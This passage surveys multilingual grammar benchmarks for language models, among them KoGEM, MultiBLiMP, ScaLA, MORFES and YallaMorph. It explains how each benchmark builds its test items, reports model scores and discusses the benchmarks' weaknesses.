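SpeakLeash has kept using the test. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a grammar score of 53% and names grammar as an area for improvement. A single overall score would not have shown this weakness. The next report, *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), gives an overall PLCC score of 71.83%.

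### Korean grammar exams for people and models

*Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced KoGEM, a Korean benchmark that contains only questions about language. Its 1,524 multiple-choice items come from four kinds of official exam for native speakers: the university entrance exam, a national achievement test, a high-school equivalency exam and the civil service exam. Three people with degrees in Korean sorted the items into five main categories and 16 subcategories.

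| Main category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Phonology (the sound system) | Sound system; sound changes |
| Morphology | Parts of speech; morphemes (the meaningful parts of words); word formation |
| Syntax | Sentence structure; features such as tense, voice and honorifics |
| Semantics | Vocabulary; word meaning; pragmatics |
| Norms | Spelling; standard language; standard pronunciation; spelling of loanwords; writing Korean in Latin letters; mixed questions |

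Kim and colleagues tested 27 models, 8 trained mainly on Korean and 19 mainly on English. For the entrance exam and the achievement test, they took human scores from published statistics based on more than 10,000 responses. For the other two exams, they paid people to answer and collected at least ten responses per question. The human average combines scores from students taking an important exam with scores from paid participants, who had less reason to try hard.

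| Category | People | Average of 27 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonology | 66.7% | 31.3% | 47.4% | 71.8% |
| Morphology | 57.0% | 37.1% | 52.6% | 79.5% |
| Syntax | 64.8% | 39.0% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Semantics | 70.8% | 51.4% | 74.6% | 89.4% |
| Norms | 54.3% | 35.7% | 46.8% | 79.1% |
| All questions | 63.0% | 40.2% | 60.0% | 81.0% |

Only o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored above the human average. Newer models would very likely do better than most of the 27 models tested, so the pattern of errors is more interesting than the total scores.

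Phonology was the models' weakest category on average but people's second best. The largest gap, more than 35 points, was on changes in pronunciation. The Korean word 국물 ("broth"), for example, is spelled *guk-mul* but pronounced *gungmul*, because the final *k* of the first syllable becomes *ng* before *m*. A Korean speaker can say the word and listen for the change, while a model that has only seen text has to know the rule and apply it. Kim and colleagues report that models improved substantially when given the kind of knowledge people get from experience, which supports this explanation. Even o1-preview, which scored 18 points higher than people overall, led by only 5 points in phonology.

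People also outscored the average model on pragmatics, by about 33 points, compared with 15 points on vocabulary. Many of the vocabulary questions are about definitions, which a model can memorize, whereas the pragmatics questions are about what a speaker intends in a particular situation.

People did relatively badly at naming parts of speech, while the models did better on this than on the rest of morphology. People also struggled with the norms of spelling and loanwords, which Koreans study at school. Almost all of these people presumably speak Korean fluently and use its parts of speech correctly. Their score of 57% in morphology means that many of them have forgotten, or never mastered, how grammarians describe word endings, not that they get 43% of those endings wrong.

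The Korean-trained models also did poorly. The best, HyperCLOVA HCX-003, scored 44.6%, while GPT-4o scored 57.9%. Kim and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the Korean models' small size and older designs, but the result also resembles Bielik's in Poland. Training on more text in a language may improve a model's writing without teaching it the terms and rules that grammar exams test.

They also suggest that reasoning at length improves Korean competence. o1-preview's large lead is consistent with this, but evidence from smaller models is mixed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.7%, slightly below the 40.2% of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Where reasoning raises a score, it may help a model analyse Korean sentences without affecting how well it writes them.

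### Luxembourgish exams from beginner to proficient

Exams for foreign learners put less weight on grammatical terms and more on understanding and choosing the right form. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (Lothritz and Cabot, 2025) uses 630 questions from Luxembourg's national language institute. The questions cover all six levels of the European scale for language learners, from A1 for beginners to C2 for proficient users, with about 100 at each level. Grammar has 165 questions, and vocabulary, reading and conversation have 155 each. The conversation questions came from listening exams, but the models received written transcripts.

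The original exams mixed multiple-choice and fill-in-the-gap questions. Lothritz and Cabot turned the gaps into multiple-choice questions so they could use one prompt for every question. This made the results easier to analyse but removed the part of the exam that required candidates to produce a correct form themselves.

They tested 45 models. The table shows the easiest and hardest levels, followed by the four kinds of question across all levels.

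| Model | A1 | C2 | Vocabulary | Grammar | Reading | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3% | 68.9% | 89.0% | 81.8% | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 92.3% | 82.5% | 93.5% | 73.9% | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 60.2% | 89.7% | 71.5% | 84.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 45.2% | 31.1% | 34.2% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 17.3% | 1.9% | 22.6% | 12.7% | 1.9% | 3.2% |

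Grammar was the hardest category for all three large models. GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on it than on vocabulary. Within grammar, the large models had the most trouble with adjectives, the past tense and case, where the options often differed by only a letter or two. The general meaning of the sentence helps less with such questions than with reading questions.

In vocabulary, models did worst on idioms and on native words they could not infer from other languages. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, so a model with good German can probably answer many of the other questions. German helps less with rules it does not share, such as the Luxembourgish rule that drops a final *n* before most consonants, so "the man" is *de Mann* but "the day" is *den Dag*. Lothritz and Cabot list violations of this rule among language models' typical errors.

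The results for the medium-sized models look wrong. Most of them did worse than random guessing, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored far below its 8-billion version. The likely cause, as with InternLM3-8B's score in Nepali, is the format of the replies, since the researchers counted a reply as invalid if it was ambiguous or differed too much from the options. Some small models also have implausible scores of zero, such as Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which scored 58.7% at level A1, 39.8% at B1 and 0% at B2.

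Lothritz and Cabot then asked whether exam scores predict how well a model writes. They had the models write headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Another language model, not among the 45, graded each text from 0 to 1 for grammar and spelling, and separately for similarity to the original headline or description. It graded each text three times to reduce random variation. Lothritz and Cabot conclude that exam scores can predict performance on such tasks.

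This is useful for a language with few other tests, because exams already exist and are cheap to run. But a headline gives a model little chance to make grammatical mistakes, and its similarity to the original depends on understanding the article as well as writing Luxembourgish. It helps that the researchers checked the judging model's ability by hand before choosing it. However, the 45 models range widely in ability, and someone choosing between Claude and GPT-4o would need to know whether the exam predicts differences among good models.

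### Grammar in a Southeast Asian suite

Regional test suites can cover grammar as well as knowledge. SEA-HELM, a collection of tests for Southeast Asian languages from the research programme AI Singapore, was designed around Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Besides the usual tasks, such as question answering, translation and summarization, it includes LINDSEA, a set of language diagnostics that linguists wrote by hand. LINDSEA originally covered only Indonesian and Tamil.

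Its items cover syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Many of the syntax items are minimal pairs, in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Indonesian, for example, has two words for "not", *bukan* before nouns and *tidak* before verbs and adjectives, so *Dia bukan guru* ("she is not a teacher") is correct and *Dia tidak guru* is not. A model can choose correctly between these sentences without knowing what a noun is. Pragmatics items test inferences, such as from "some of the guests left" to "not all of them left".

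Writing such items by hand lets linguists target features that matter in a particular language, but every new language takes expert time. That helps explain why the diagnostics started with fewer languages than the rest of the suite. A model's overall SEA-HELM score combines grammar with many other abilities, so readers can learn much about its grammar only from the separate LINDSEA results.

### Stating a rule and following it

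Linguists distinguish metalinguistic knowledge, which is knowledge about a language, from command of the language. A Polish pupil may know that a negated verb takes the genitive and still write *Nie mam książkę* in a hurry, while another may always write the correct *książki* without knowing what a genitive is. The Korean human scores suggest how far knowledge and command can diverge in people, and there is little reason to assume they go together in models.

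Exam-style grammar questions mix tests of metalinguistic knowledge with tests of command of the language. Asking which case follows a negated verb tests the first, while asking for the right form of *książka* ("book") to fill a gap tests the second. If the question offers four forms to choose from, the model can either pick the one that fits best, as a native speaker would, or work out the answer from the rule. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used, and a model that needs the rule may not apply it when writing an email.

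*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* tests knowledge about grammar almost in isolation. Its questions come from the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of 192 linguistic features across 2,660 languages. It has 76,475 entries, since not every feature is recorded for every language. The researchers turned each feature into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm", and asked it about every language with an entry for that feature. The questions were in English, so a model did not have to read or write the language it was asked about.

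| Model or method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer for the feature | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.6% |
| Random guessing | 23.4% |

All three models scored lower than they would have by always giving the answer that is most common worldwide. The researchers describe all three as well above chance, but Gemma was only about one point above it. These are older models, and the prompt told them to answer without explaining, so a current reasoning model would probably do better.

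Most of the 2,660 languages have almost no digital text, so the researchers also examined a sample of 100 varied languages for which WALS has many entries. GPT-4o scored 69.8% on English, 66.5% on Finnish and 25.4% on Maricopa, a Native American language. Its accuracy correlated with the amount of digital material a language has (Spearman correlation of 0.73). Of eight possible predictors of a language's score, the size of its Wikipedia was the most informative for all three models.

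This does not show whether the models learned from descriptions of a language or from text written in it, because languages with a large Wikipedia usually have plenty of both. GPT-4o did better on the areas of grammar that had more Google search results (a correlation of 0.72 across nine areas), which points towards learning from descriptions. The pattern was weaker for Gemma and practically absent for Llama.

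GPT-4o writes English with very few grammatical errors, yet it got about three in ten questions about English wrong. This is the clearest sign that a model can use a language well without knowing as much about it. Some of those errors reflect the database's categories more than the model's knowledge. For example, one question has five options for the number of consonants in English, ranging from "small" to "large". WALS classifies 19 to 25 consonants as "average", so a model could know that English has about 24 and still choose "moderately large".

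The same study reviews ELQA, another example that does not depend on such categories. ELQA contains more than 70,000 questions about English that learners asked on two online forums. Models answered them in fluent English, following rules that they could not explain correctly. Their explanations were often partly wrong or misleading, and the models did worse on grammar than on meaning.

The WALS study did not test for the reverse, a model that can state a rule but doesn't follow it. Lillepalu and Alumäe's Estonian results come closer, since Qwen2-72B did well on the national exams but got most of the case forms wrong. But those exams are only partly about Estonian, so they don't show that the model could state the rules it broke.

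A tester can find out whether a model would write *Nie mam książki* by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the correct and incorrect versions, or by leaving out the noun and asking the model to supply it.

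## Minimal pairs and altered sentences made from annotated text

Comparing probabilities requires pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, like LINDSEA's minimal pairs. A program can make these pairs from text whose grammar people have already annotated. This costs much less than having linguists write the pairs by hand, and it can cover far more languages.

Such tests usually follow BLiMP, an English collection that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. According to *RuBLiMP* (2024), which introduced a Russian counterpart, BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, covering 12 areas of English grammar, including agreement, irregular verb forms and ellipsis. A program generated the sentences by filling templates with words from a dictionary.

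Templates produce thousands of pairs quickly, but the pairs can be very similar. English words such as "ever" and "anymore" need a negative or similar context, so "she drinks milk anymore" sounds wrong. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLiMPPI* that all 7,000 BLiMP pairs that test such words use "ever". English templates also cannot test features that English lacks, such as verbs that change with the gender of the subject. Teams in other countries therefore built their own collections for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch and a few other languages, some from templates, some from examples in linguistics journals and some by hand.

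### How MultiBLiMP makes a pair

A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked each word's part of speech, grammatical features and relation to other words. Universal Dependencies brings together 296 treebanks for 168 languages under one annotation scheme, so the same program can look for subjects and verbs in all of them. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses these treebanks to test whether models make verbs agree with their subjects.

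Suppose a treebank contains the Greek sentence Τα σκυλιά στο δωμάτιό μου κοιμούνται ("The dogs in my room are sleeping"). Its annotation marks σκυλιά ("dogs") as a plural noun and as the subject of κοιμούνται ("are sleeping"). The program searches for subject-verb links like this one. It skips sentences with marked typos or foreign words. It also skips subjects joined by a word like "and", because the joined parts may differ in number or gender.

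Before changing the verb, the program checks that the language requires agreement. In the Dutch treebanks, 98.9% of plural subjects that come before their verb have a plural verb. In Turkish only 16.1% do, because a singular verb is also correct and more common. If the singular verb were treated as an error in Turkish, a model would be penalized for preferring a correct sentence. Jumelet and colleagues dropped the kinds of agreement whose rate was significantly below 90%, but kept those for which the treebank had too few examples to decide. In 14 of the 101 languages, all the pairs test kinds of agreement with too few examples.

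Next, the program looks up κοιμούνται in UniMorph, a database of word forms, or in a list of forms gathered from the treebanks. It finds the singular form with the same person and tense, κοιμάται, and puts it into the sentence. In other sentences, it changes the person or gender instead of the number.

The procedure produced 1.4 million pairs. The researchers kept 128,321 of them, with at most 100 for each combination of features and word order, chosen to vary the words and the difficulty.

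### One pair in numbers

A language model gives each word (strictly, each piece of a word) a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five Greek words before the verb have a combined probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. After them, the model gives κοιμούνται a probability of 0.02 and κοιμάται 0.004. The correct sentence then has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the incorrect one 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The model gets the pair right because the correct sentence is five times as probable.

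Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy does not measure how close each decision was. With these numbers, a model that chose words at random according to their probabilities would write the wrong form one time in six when it used this verb in the present tense. An accuracy of 99% therefore does not mean that 99% of the verbs a model writes will agree with their subjects. Jumelet and colleagues also report the average difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, which measures the margin. In the example, the difference is ln 5, or about 1.61.

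These tests compare whole sentences because the verb may come first in Greek, as in Κοιμούνται τα σκυλιά ("the dogs are sleeping"). Here are invented probabilities for that order.

| | Plural verb (correct) | Singular verb (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| The verb as first word | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Τα σκυλιά after that verb | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Whole sentence | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The singular verb is the more probable opening, and this is not a mistake because the subject could still be singular. The error appears only when "the dogs" follows.

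### Results by language and training data

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They also tested Goldfish, a set of very small models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages.

| Language | Pairs | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Goldfish |
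|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 770 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| Greek | 1,096 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Polish | 3,272 | 96.7% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Icelandic | 2,801 | 91.0% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Welsh | 1,120 | 94.0% | 90.3% | 99.4% |
| Wolof | 705 | 86.1% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Northern Sami | 2,536 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 96.9% |

Llama and Gemma both averaged 90.2% across all languages. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, to see how accuracy depends on training data. Llama averaged 97.8% on the most common 10% of languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%. Larger models also did better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was significantly more accurate than the 8-billion version in 48 languages and significantly less accurate in none.

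The most surprising results came from the Goldfish models, which averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover. Gemma averaged 93.2% and Llama 92.6% on the same languages, though both are hundreds of times larger. A Goldfish model would almost certainly score little better than chance on an exam in medicine or law. Yet the Goldfish model for Northern Sami makes verbs agree far more reliably than Gemma does, so a model can master this part of a language's grammar with hardly any knowledge of the world. A developer who compared these two models on exam questions would choose Gemma and get a model that is much worse at agreement.

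The same results suggest the test is easy for any model trained on enough text in the language. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple", since Goldfish averages 95.8% on European languages. A high score in Greek or Polish mainly rules out a serious weakness.

Training a model for chat appeared to lower its score. Gemma's fell from 90.2% to 85.8%, and a regression across the 42 models estimated an average loss of about 3.3 points. This could matter a good deal because people mostly use the chat versions. But chat models have learned to answer requests, so the probability they give to an isolated sentence may be a poorer guide to what they would write in a reply. The researchers also presented the sentences to Gemma in its usual chat format, which did not raise its score.

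The models' margins were also smaller when a noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number or gender, like the singular "room" between "dogs" and its verb. Distance alone did not have this effect. The models also did worse when the correct verb form split into more pieces than the incorrect one. A form's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the score depends partly on how a model divides words.

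### What the agreement pairs leave out

Every pair tests agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. A model could score 100% in Greek and still write παύσους for παύσης, because that mistake is in a noun's ending. The benchmark does not include Chinese or Japanese, whose verbs do not change with the subject's person or number. Swahili verbs do agree with their subjects, but Swahili is missing too, presumably for lack of suitable annotated text. Most of the pairs are in Indo-European languages, which have both more treebanks and more agreement of this kind.

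The number of pairs ranges from 8,832 in Russian to 7 in Gujarati. All the models scored 100% in Gujarati, but random guessing would also get all seven pairs right once in 128 attempts. In Tupinambá, an Indigenous language of Brazil, no model got more than one of the nine pairs right. Random guessing would do that badly only about 2% of the time, so something other than a lack of knowledge probably biased the models towards the wrong forms, such as the way the words are split into pieces or a fault in the pairs.

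Nobody has read all 128,321 pairs, so some may be faulty. Jumelet and colleagues made spot checks and corrected some languages on the advice of experts. Güven and colleagues checked more systematically when they made 12,866 pairs for words like "anymore" in 33 languages, again mostly from treebanks. Reviewers in 17 of the languages gave 638 judgments on a sample, and 9.6% of the judgments were that the pair did not show the intended contrast, rising to 30% for English. These rates probably overstate the problem, because a third of the sample consisted of pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the "wrong" sentence. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty pairs. Breaking an agreement rule, as Jumelet and colleagues did, is also simpler than finding a context where "anymore" is definitely impossible.

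*BLiMPPI* shows that the method can extend beyond agreement, though with much more work on each language. It also reports scores for a crude model that uses only how common strings of up to five words are. That model got 52.8% of the pairs right in Czech, close to chance, but 89.5% in Finnish. Most of the Finnish pairs therefore require little more than familiarity with common word sequences.

### ScaLA and the EuroEval leaderboard

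ScaLA also starts from treebanks but alters the sentences more crudely. *ScandEval* (2023), by Dan Nielsen, introduced it for Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese and the two written forms of Norwegian. A program either deletes one word or swaps two neighbouring words. "The dogs in my room are sleeping" might become "the dogs my room are sleeping" or "the in dogs my room are sleeping". The model then labels one sentence at a time, altered or not, as acceptable or unacceptable. The task mostly tests word order and missing words. It is a weak test of inflection because the program never changes a word's ending.

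ScandEval has since become EuroEval, a leaderboard that covered 18 European languages in October 2025. ScaLA has spread with it because it needs only a treebank and no translators. When EuroEval added European Portuguese, four of the seven new datasets were machine translations, and ScaLA was among the other three, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*.

Deleting a word does not always make a sentence ungrammatical. Nielsen checked a sample of the Danish sentences but none in the other languages. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, reviewed the Icelandic sentences and found some that were still grammatical after the change, including one where the program had deleted the word for "bill" from "in this bill", leaving "in this". Most of the Icelandic text comes from transcripts of parliamentary speeches, and some sentences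 labelled correct are interrupted by a note that the speaker of the house rang a bell.

Such errors put a ceiling on the score. If half the test sentences were altered and one in ten of those were still grammatical, a perfect judge of Icelandic would score 95%. The ranking of the best models could then depend largely on the faulty items.

*DaLA* (2025) tries to improve on this for Danish by basing its changes on errors in real writing. It starts from the same treebank and has 3,828 altered sentences, each with its correct original.

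EuroEval is unusually helpful for studying how models' grammar relates to their knowledge, because its official Icelandic set includes both ScaLA and a multiple-choice knowledge test, run on the same models under the same conditions. EuroEval also posts its full results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so anyone can calculate the rank correlation between the models' ScaLA and knowledge scores. The result would need careful interpretation, because mislabelled sentences would lower the correlation and a wide range of model sizes would raise it. A language model also wrote the incorrect answer options for the Icelandic knowledge test, which may make some questions too easy.

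A broader Icelandic leaderboard, from the company Miðeind, covers 59 models and includes a test of grammatical errors, a test of case endings, and questions drawn from Icelandic Wikipedia.

### Asking a model for its judgment

MultiBLiMP tests 42 models and, like *BLiMPPI*, includes only models that researchers can run themselves. Claude, GPT and Gemini are absent because companies that sell access to models often withhold the probabilities the test relies on. An interface that showed only the few most likely next words of a reply would not be enough, because the test needs the probability of a complete sentence that the tester supplies. For these models, a tester has to ask whether a sentence is correct, as ScaLA does.

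Asking a model which of two sentences is correct can give a different result from comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods and found that the models' stated judgments were generally worse than their probabilities. The two agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. This makes sense because answering the question takes more than grammar. A model that reliably writes κοιμούνται after "the dogs in my room" can still fail to interpret the question, compare the sentences or name the right one. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad result from prompting does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical rule.

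Jumelet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on prompting. Dentella and colleagues (2023) found GPT-3's prompted judgments poor, and Hu and colleagues (2024) got better results from probabilities. But Song and colleagues (2025) found that prompting depends heavily on a model's size and that for larger models it gives better results than probabilities do. Hu and Levy's warning therefore applies most clearly to small models and to models from 2023. The strongest current models can probably handle the question itself without difficulty.

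With a strong model, the risk may be the opposite. As in the grammar exams, the model may reject an error by reasoning from a rule that it does not always follow when it writes, so a high prompted score is weaker evidence about the grammar of its own writing.

Items that suit prompting do not always suit probability comparisons. *Copy First, Translate Later* notes that LINDSEA's makers tested models by prompting and never validated the Indonesian pairs for comparing probabilities. In some of those pairs, both sentences are grammatical but only one describes something plausible, so the pair tests common sense as well as Indonesian.

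Prompting does at least provide grammar scores for commercial models, including scores on MELA, a 2024 collection of acceptability judgments in ten languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* summarises MELA's results as showing that the best models judged sentences about as well as people do and that open models lagged well behind closed ones. None of the ten languages is low-resource, though, and MultiBLiMP scores fell furthest in low-resource languages.

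## Greek and Arabic tests of word forms

MultiBLiMP and ScaLA present a model with finished sentences, but a model writing a letter in Greek has to produce the right word forms itself. An inflection test checks this ability directly. The model receives a word and a description, such as "genitive singular", and has to write the matching form.

Such tests are older than today's chatbots. SIGMORPHON, an association of researchers who study word structure with computers, began a series of inflection contests in 2016. *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task* (2017) covered 52 languages, and *The CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2018 Shared Task* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2018) covered 103, including Greek and Arabic. Entrants trained a program on up to 10,000 examples and then tested it on up to 1,000 others. In one example, the program is given "hug" and a code for the past tense, and the correct answer is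 "hugged". The organizers took most of the forms automatically from Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers.

The entrants built their programs only for inflection, so the results show how much a program can learn about Greek endings from a list of examples, but not what a general language model has learned from ordinary text. Two benchmarks from 2026, MORFES for Greek and YallaMorph for Arabic, test general models on much the same task.

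### How MORFES works

MORFES has 500 items, each about a different Greek word: 300 verbs, 100 nouns and 100 adjectives. Most are verbs because a Greek verb has around a hundred forms, while a noun has only a few. Half the items require a single form, and the rest require a full paradigm, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense, or every case of a noun in the singular and plural. Perros and colleagues favoured forms in which the stem changes as well as the ending, such as παρέλαβα ("I received"), from παραλαμβάνω.

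Each item appears in two modes, recognition and production. In recognition, the model chooses among four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the wrong candidates differ from the right one in a single feature, such as person or tense, and others have an ending from the wrong class or a misplaced accent. The most probable candidate, adjusted for length, counts as the model's choice. In production, the model sees no candidates and writes the form or forms itself.

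The test accepts any form on its list of answers, so both παύσης and παύσεως are correct for the genitive of παύση, with or without the article, but the accent must be exact. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the items, and a native-speaking linguist corrected them and wrote the lists of accepted answers. No second linguist checked them, so the first could have missed an acceptable variant. Perros and colleagues argue that the lack of a second check matters little because the rules of inflection determine the answer, and they are mostly right.

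They also preferred rarer words, since a model may simply remember the forms of a common one. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per billion words).

A value of 3 therefore means 1,000 occurrences per billion words. The researchers preferred words at 3 or below and avoided those at 4 or above. Of the words they chose, 224 were at 3 or below, 254 were between 3 and 4, and 8 were at 4 or above, mainly irregular verbs such as είμαι ("be"). The other 14 had no value. The words are uncommon but not obscure. A model trained on a billion words of Greek would have encountered a word with a value of 3 about a thousand times, though perhaps not in the form being tested.

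### Recognizing a form and producing it

Perros and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and also ran GreekMMLU, the collection of Greek exam questions, on them. In the table, a production item counts as correct only if every form in it is correct, and each score has its rank beside it.

| Model | GreekMMLU | Rank | Recognition | Rank | Production | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 83.4% | 1.5 | 91.2% | 1 | 84.0% | 1 |
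| Sophea-Titan-1 | 83.4% | 1.5 | 84.2% | 2 | 71.4% | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.8% | 3 | 64.0% | 8 | 52.6% | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.5% | 4 | 81.8% | 4 | 63.0% | 3 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 72.4% | 5 | 83.6% | 3 | 36.0% | 5 |
| Krikri-8B | 67.3% | 6 | 81.6% | 5 | 30.2% | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 7 | 77.4% | 6 | 35.0% | 6 |
| Meltemi-7B | 63.7% | 8 | 76.8% | 7 | 13.6% | 8 |

Every model did worse in production than in recognition. Meltemi, a model built for Greek, recognized 76.8% of the forms but answered only 13.6% of the production items correctly (68 out of 500). EuroLLM and Sophea-Titan scored almost the same in recognition, but Sophea-Titan got about twice as many production items right, a difference that a multiple-choice grammar test would not have shown.

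All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the drop, but less than it would if errors were random. Sophea-Genesis wrote 85.7% of the individual forms in its full verb paradigms correctly, and got all six persons right for 79.3% of the verbs. With random errors, it would have got all six right for only about 40% (0.857⁶). The errors must therefore cluster, probably because a wrong stem spoils all six forms at once. The weaker models still score low when each form is counted separately, with EuroLLM at 38.5%, Krikri at 30.5% and Meltemi at 9.4%.

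Some of Meltemi's failures may come from trouble following instructions rather than weak Greek. The prompt told the models to write only the forms, one per line, without grammatical labels or pronouns. On IFEval, an English test of how well models follow such instructions, Meltemi scored 35.1%, while the others scored between 71% and 91%. Its production score therefore probably understates its knowledge of Greek. Krikri, also built for Greek, scored 81.1% on IFEval, so trouble following instructions is a much weaker explanation for its production score of 30.2%.

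Perros and colleagues suggest that the models built for Greek may rely more on memorized forms than on rules. That is possible, but size could also explain the results, since these are the two smallest models in the table. Separate scores for rarer and more common words would have tested the idea, but the researchers did not report them. Small size alone does not prevent a model from learning inflection. Lillepalu and Alumäe's Estonian version of Llama was about as small and inflected well, although it was tested on a different and perhaps easier set of words.

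### GreekMMLU as a guide to production

The two Sophea models tie on GreekMMLU, so each gets the average of ranks 1 and 2. The squared differences between the GreekMMLU and production ranks add up to 4.5, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4.5 / (8 × 63) = 0.95.

For recognition, the squared rank differences add up to 32.5, so ρ is 0.61. Oddly, the exam seems to be a better predictor of how well a model writes word forms than of how well it recognizes them.

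Gemma causes this difference. It is third on GreekMMLU and last in recognition, and without it both correlations are about 0.95. Its recognition score also looks doubtful, because Gemma is the only model that wrote a larger share of individual forms correctly (68.5%) than it recognized (64.0%). In the same study it scored 63.3% on the English MMLU, slightly below the much smaller Krikri. The researchers scored multiple-choice questions without the chat format Gemma was trained to use. This may have put it at a disadvantage, although its GreekMMLU score does not seem to have suffered.

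GreekMMLU thus ranks these models in nearly the same order as the production test, but a model's exam score is a poor guide to how well it does in production. EuroLLM answers 72.4% of the exam questions correctly but only 36.0% of the production items. The exam also doesn't help much in choosing between models with similar scores. The two Sophea models have the same GreekMMLU score but are 12.6 points apart in production, and Gemma scores 2.3 points higher than Qwen3.6 on the exam but 10.4 points lower in production.

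The exam scores seem fairly reliable. Those for Meltemi, Krikri and EuroLLM are within three points of the ones Zhang and colleagues published. Qwen3-32B's 65.1% looks low, since they measured 73.2% for an older Qwen model of the same size. If its true score were just above EuroLLM's, the correlation with production would still be 0.95.

With only eight models, these correlations are uncertain. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.72 to 0.99 for production and −0.16 to 0.92 for recognition. The models are also related. Perros and colleagues work at Sophea AI in Athens, which developed both Sophea models, and they made Sophea-Genesis by training Qwen3.6-27B further. The developers of the winning model therefore also designed the test. They kept the 500 words out of the model's inflection training, but none of the other models is known to have had similar training. Without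 the two Sophea models, the correlation with production is 0.89.

The comparison also leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini, and all eight models answered without reasoning first. The strongest current systems may inflect Greek much better than any model in the table.

### YallaMorph and Arabic

A single Arabic word can express a whole English clause. *Wayaktubūnahā* means "and they write it", with "and" and "it" attached to the verb as what linguists call clitics. Arabic also builds words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants, so making a word plural may change the vowels inside it, as when *lajna* ("committee") becomes *lijān*.

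*YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write Arabic word forms. Its 663,804 items cover 4,795 verbs, nouns and adjectives. They are a sample from a database of 36,101 words, which with clitics could produce more than four billion combinations of word and features. The sample is balanced by word frequency, type of root and other properties. For each item, the model receives the word, its part of speech, an English translation and a list of features, and must write the matching form. In about 13% of the items, the requested form doesn't exist, and the model should recognize this. For instance, *maktab* ("office") has no feminine form, and adding the feminine ending produces *maktaba* ("library").

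A conventional rule-based program generated the correct answers, which made such a large test possible. Any mistake in the program's rules or dictionary therefore becomes a mistake in the answer key.

Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, so Reda and colleagues scored the answers both with and without them. These are the results for prompts in English.

| Model | With vowel marks, no examples | With vowel marks, ten examples | Without vowel marks, ten examples |
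|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 49.7% | 60.7% |
| Fanar-2-27B | 5.1% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Jais-2-70B | 8.2% | 9.1% | 20.9% |
| ALLaM-7B | 4.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| Jais-2-8B | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

The Arabic models Fanar, Jais and ALLaM all did far worse than GPT-5.4. As in Greek, models made for the language did not necessarily inflect words well. Size explains only part of the gap, since Fanar beat the much larger Jais-2-70B.

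Some models had trouble with the task itself. Fanar's score rose fourfold when it was given ten examples, too few to teach it much Arabic. Without examples, Jais-2-8B answered "book" to 30,085 unrelated items, and Fanar sometimes returned the letters that open a chapter of the Quran. The feature lists include many terms such as "jussive" and "construct state", so the task also requires knowledge of how grammarians describe Arabic, which many fluent speakers would struggle with too.

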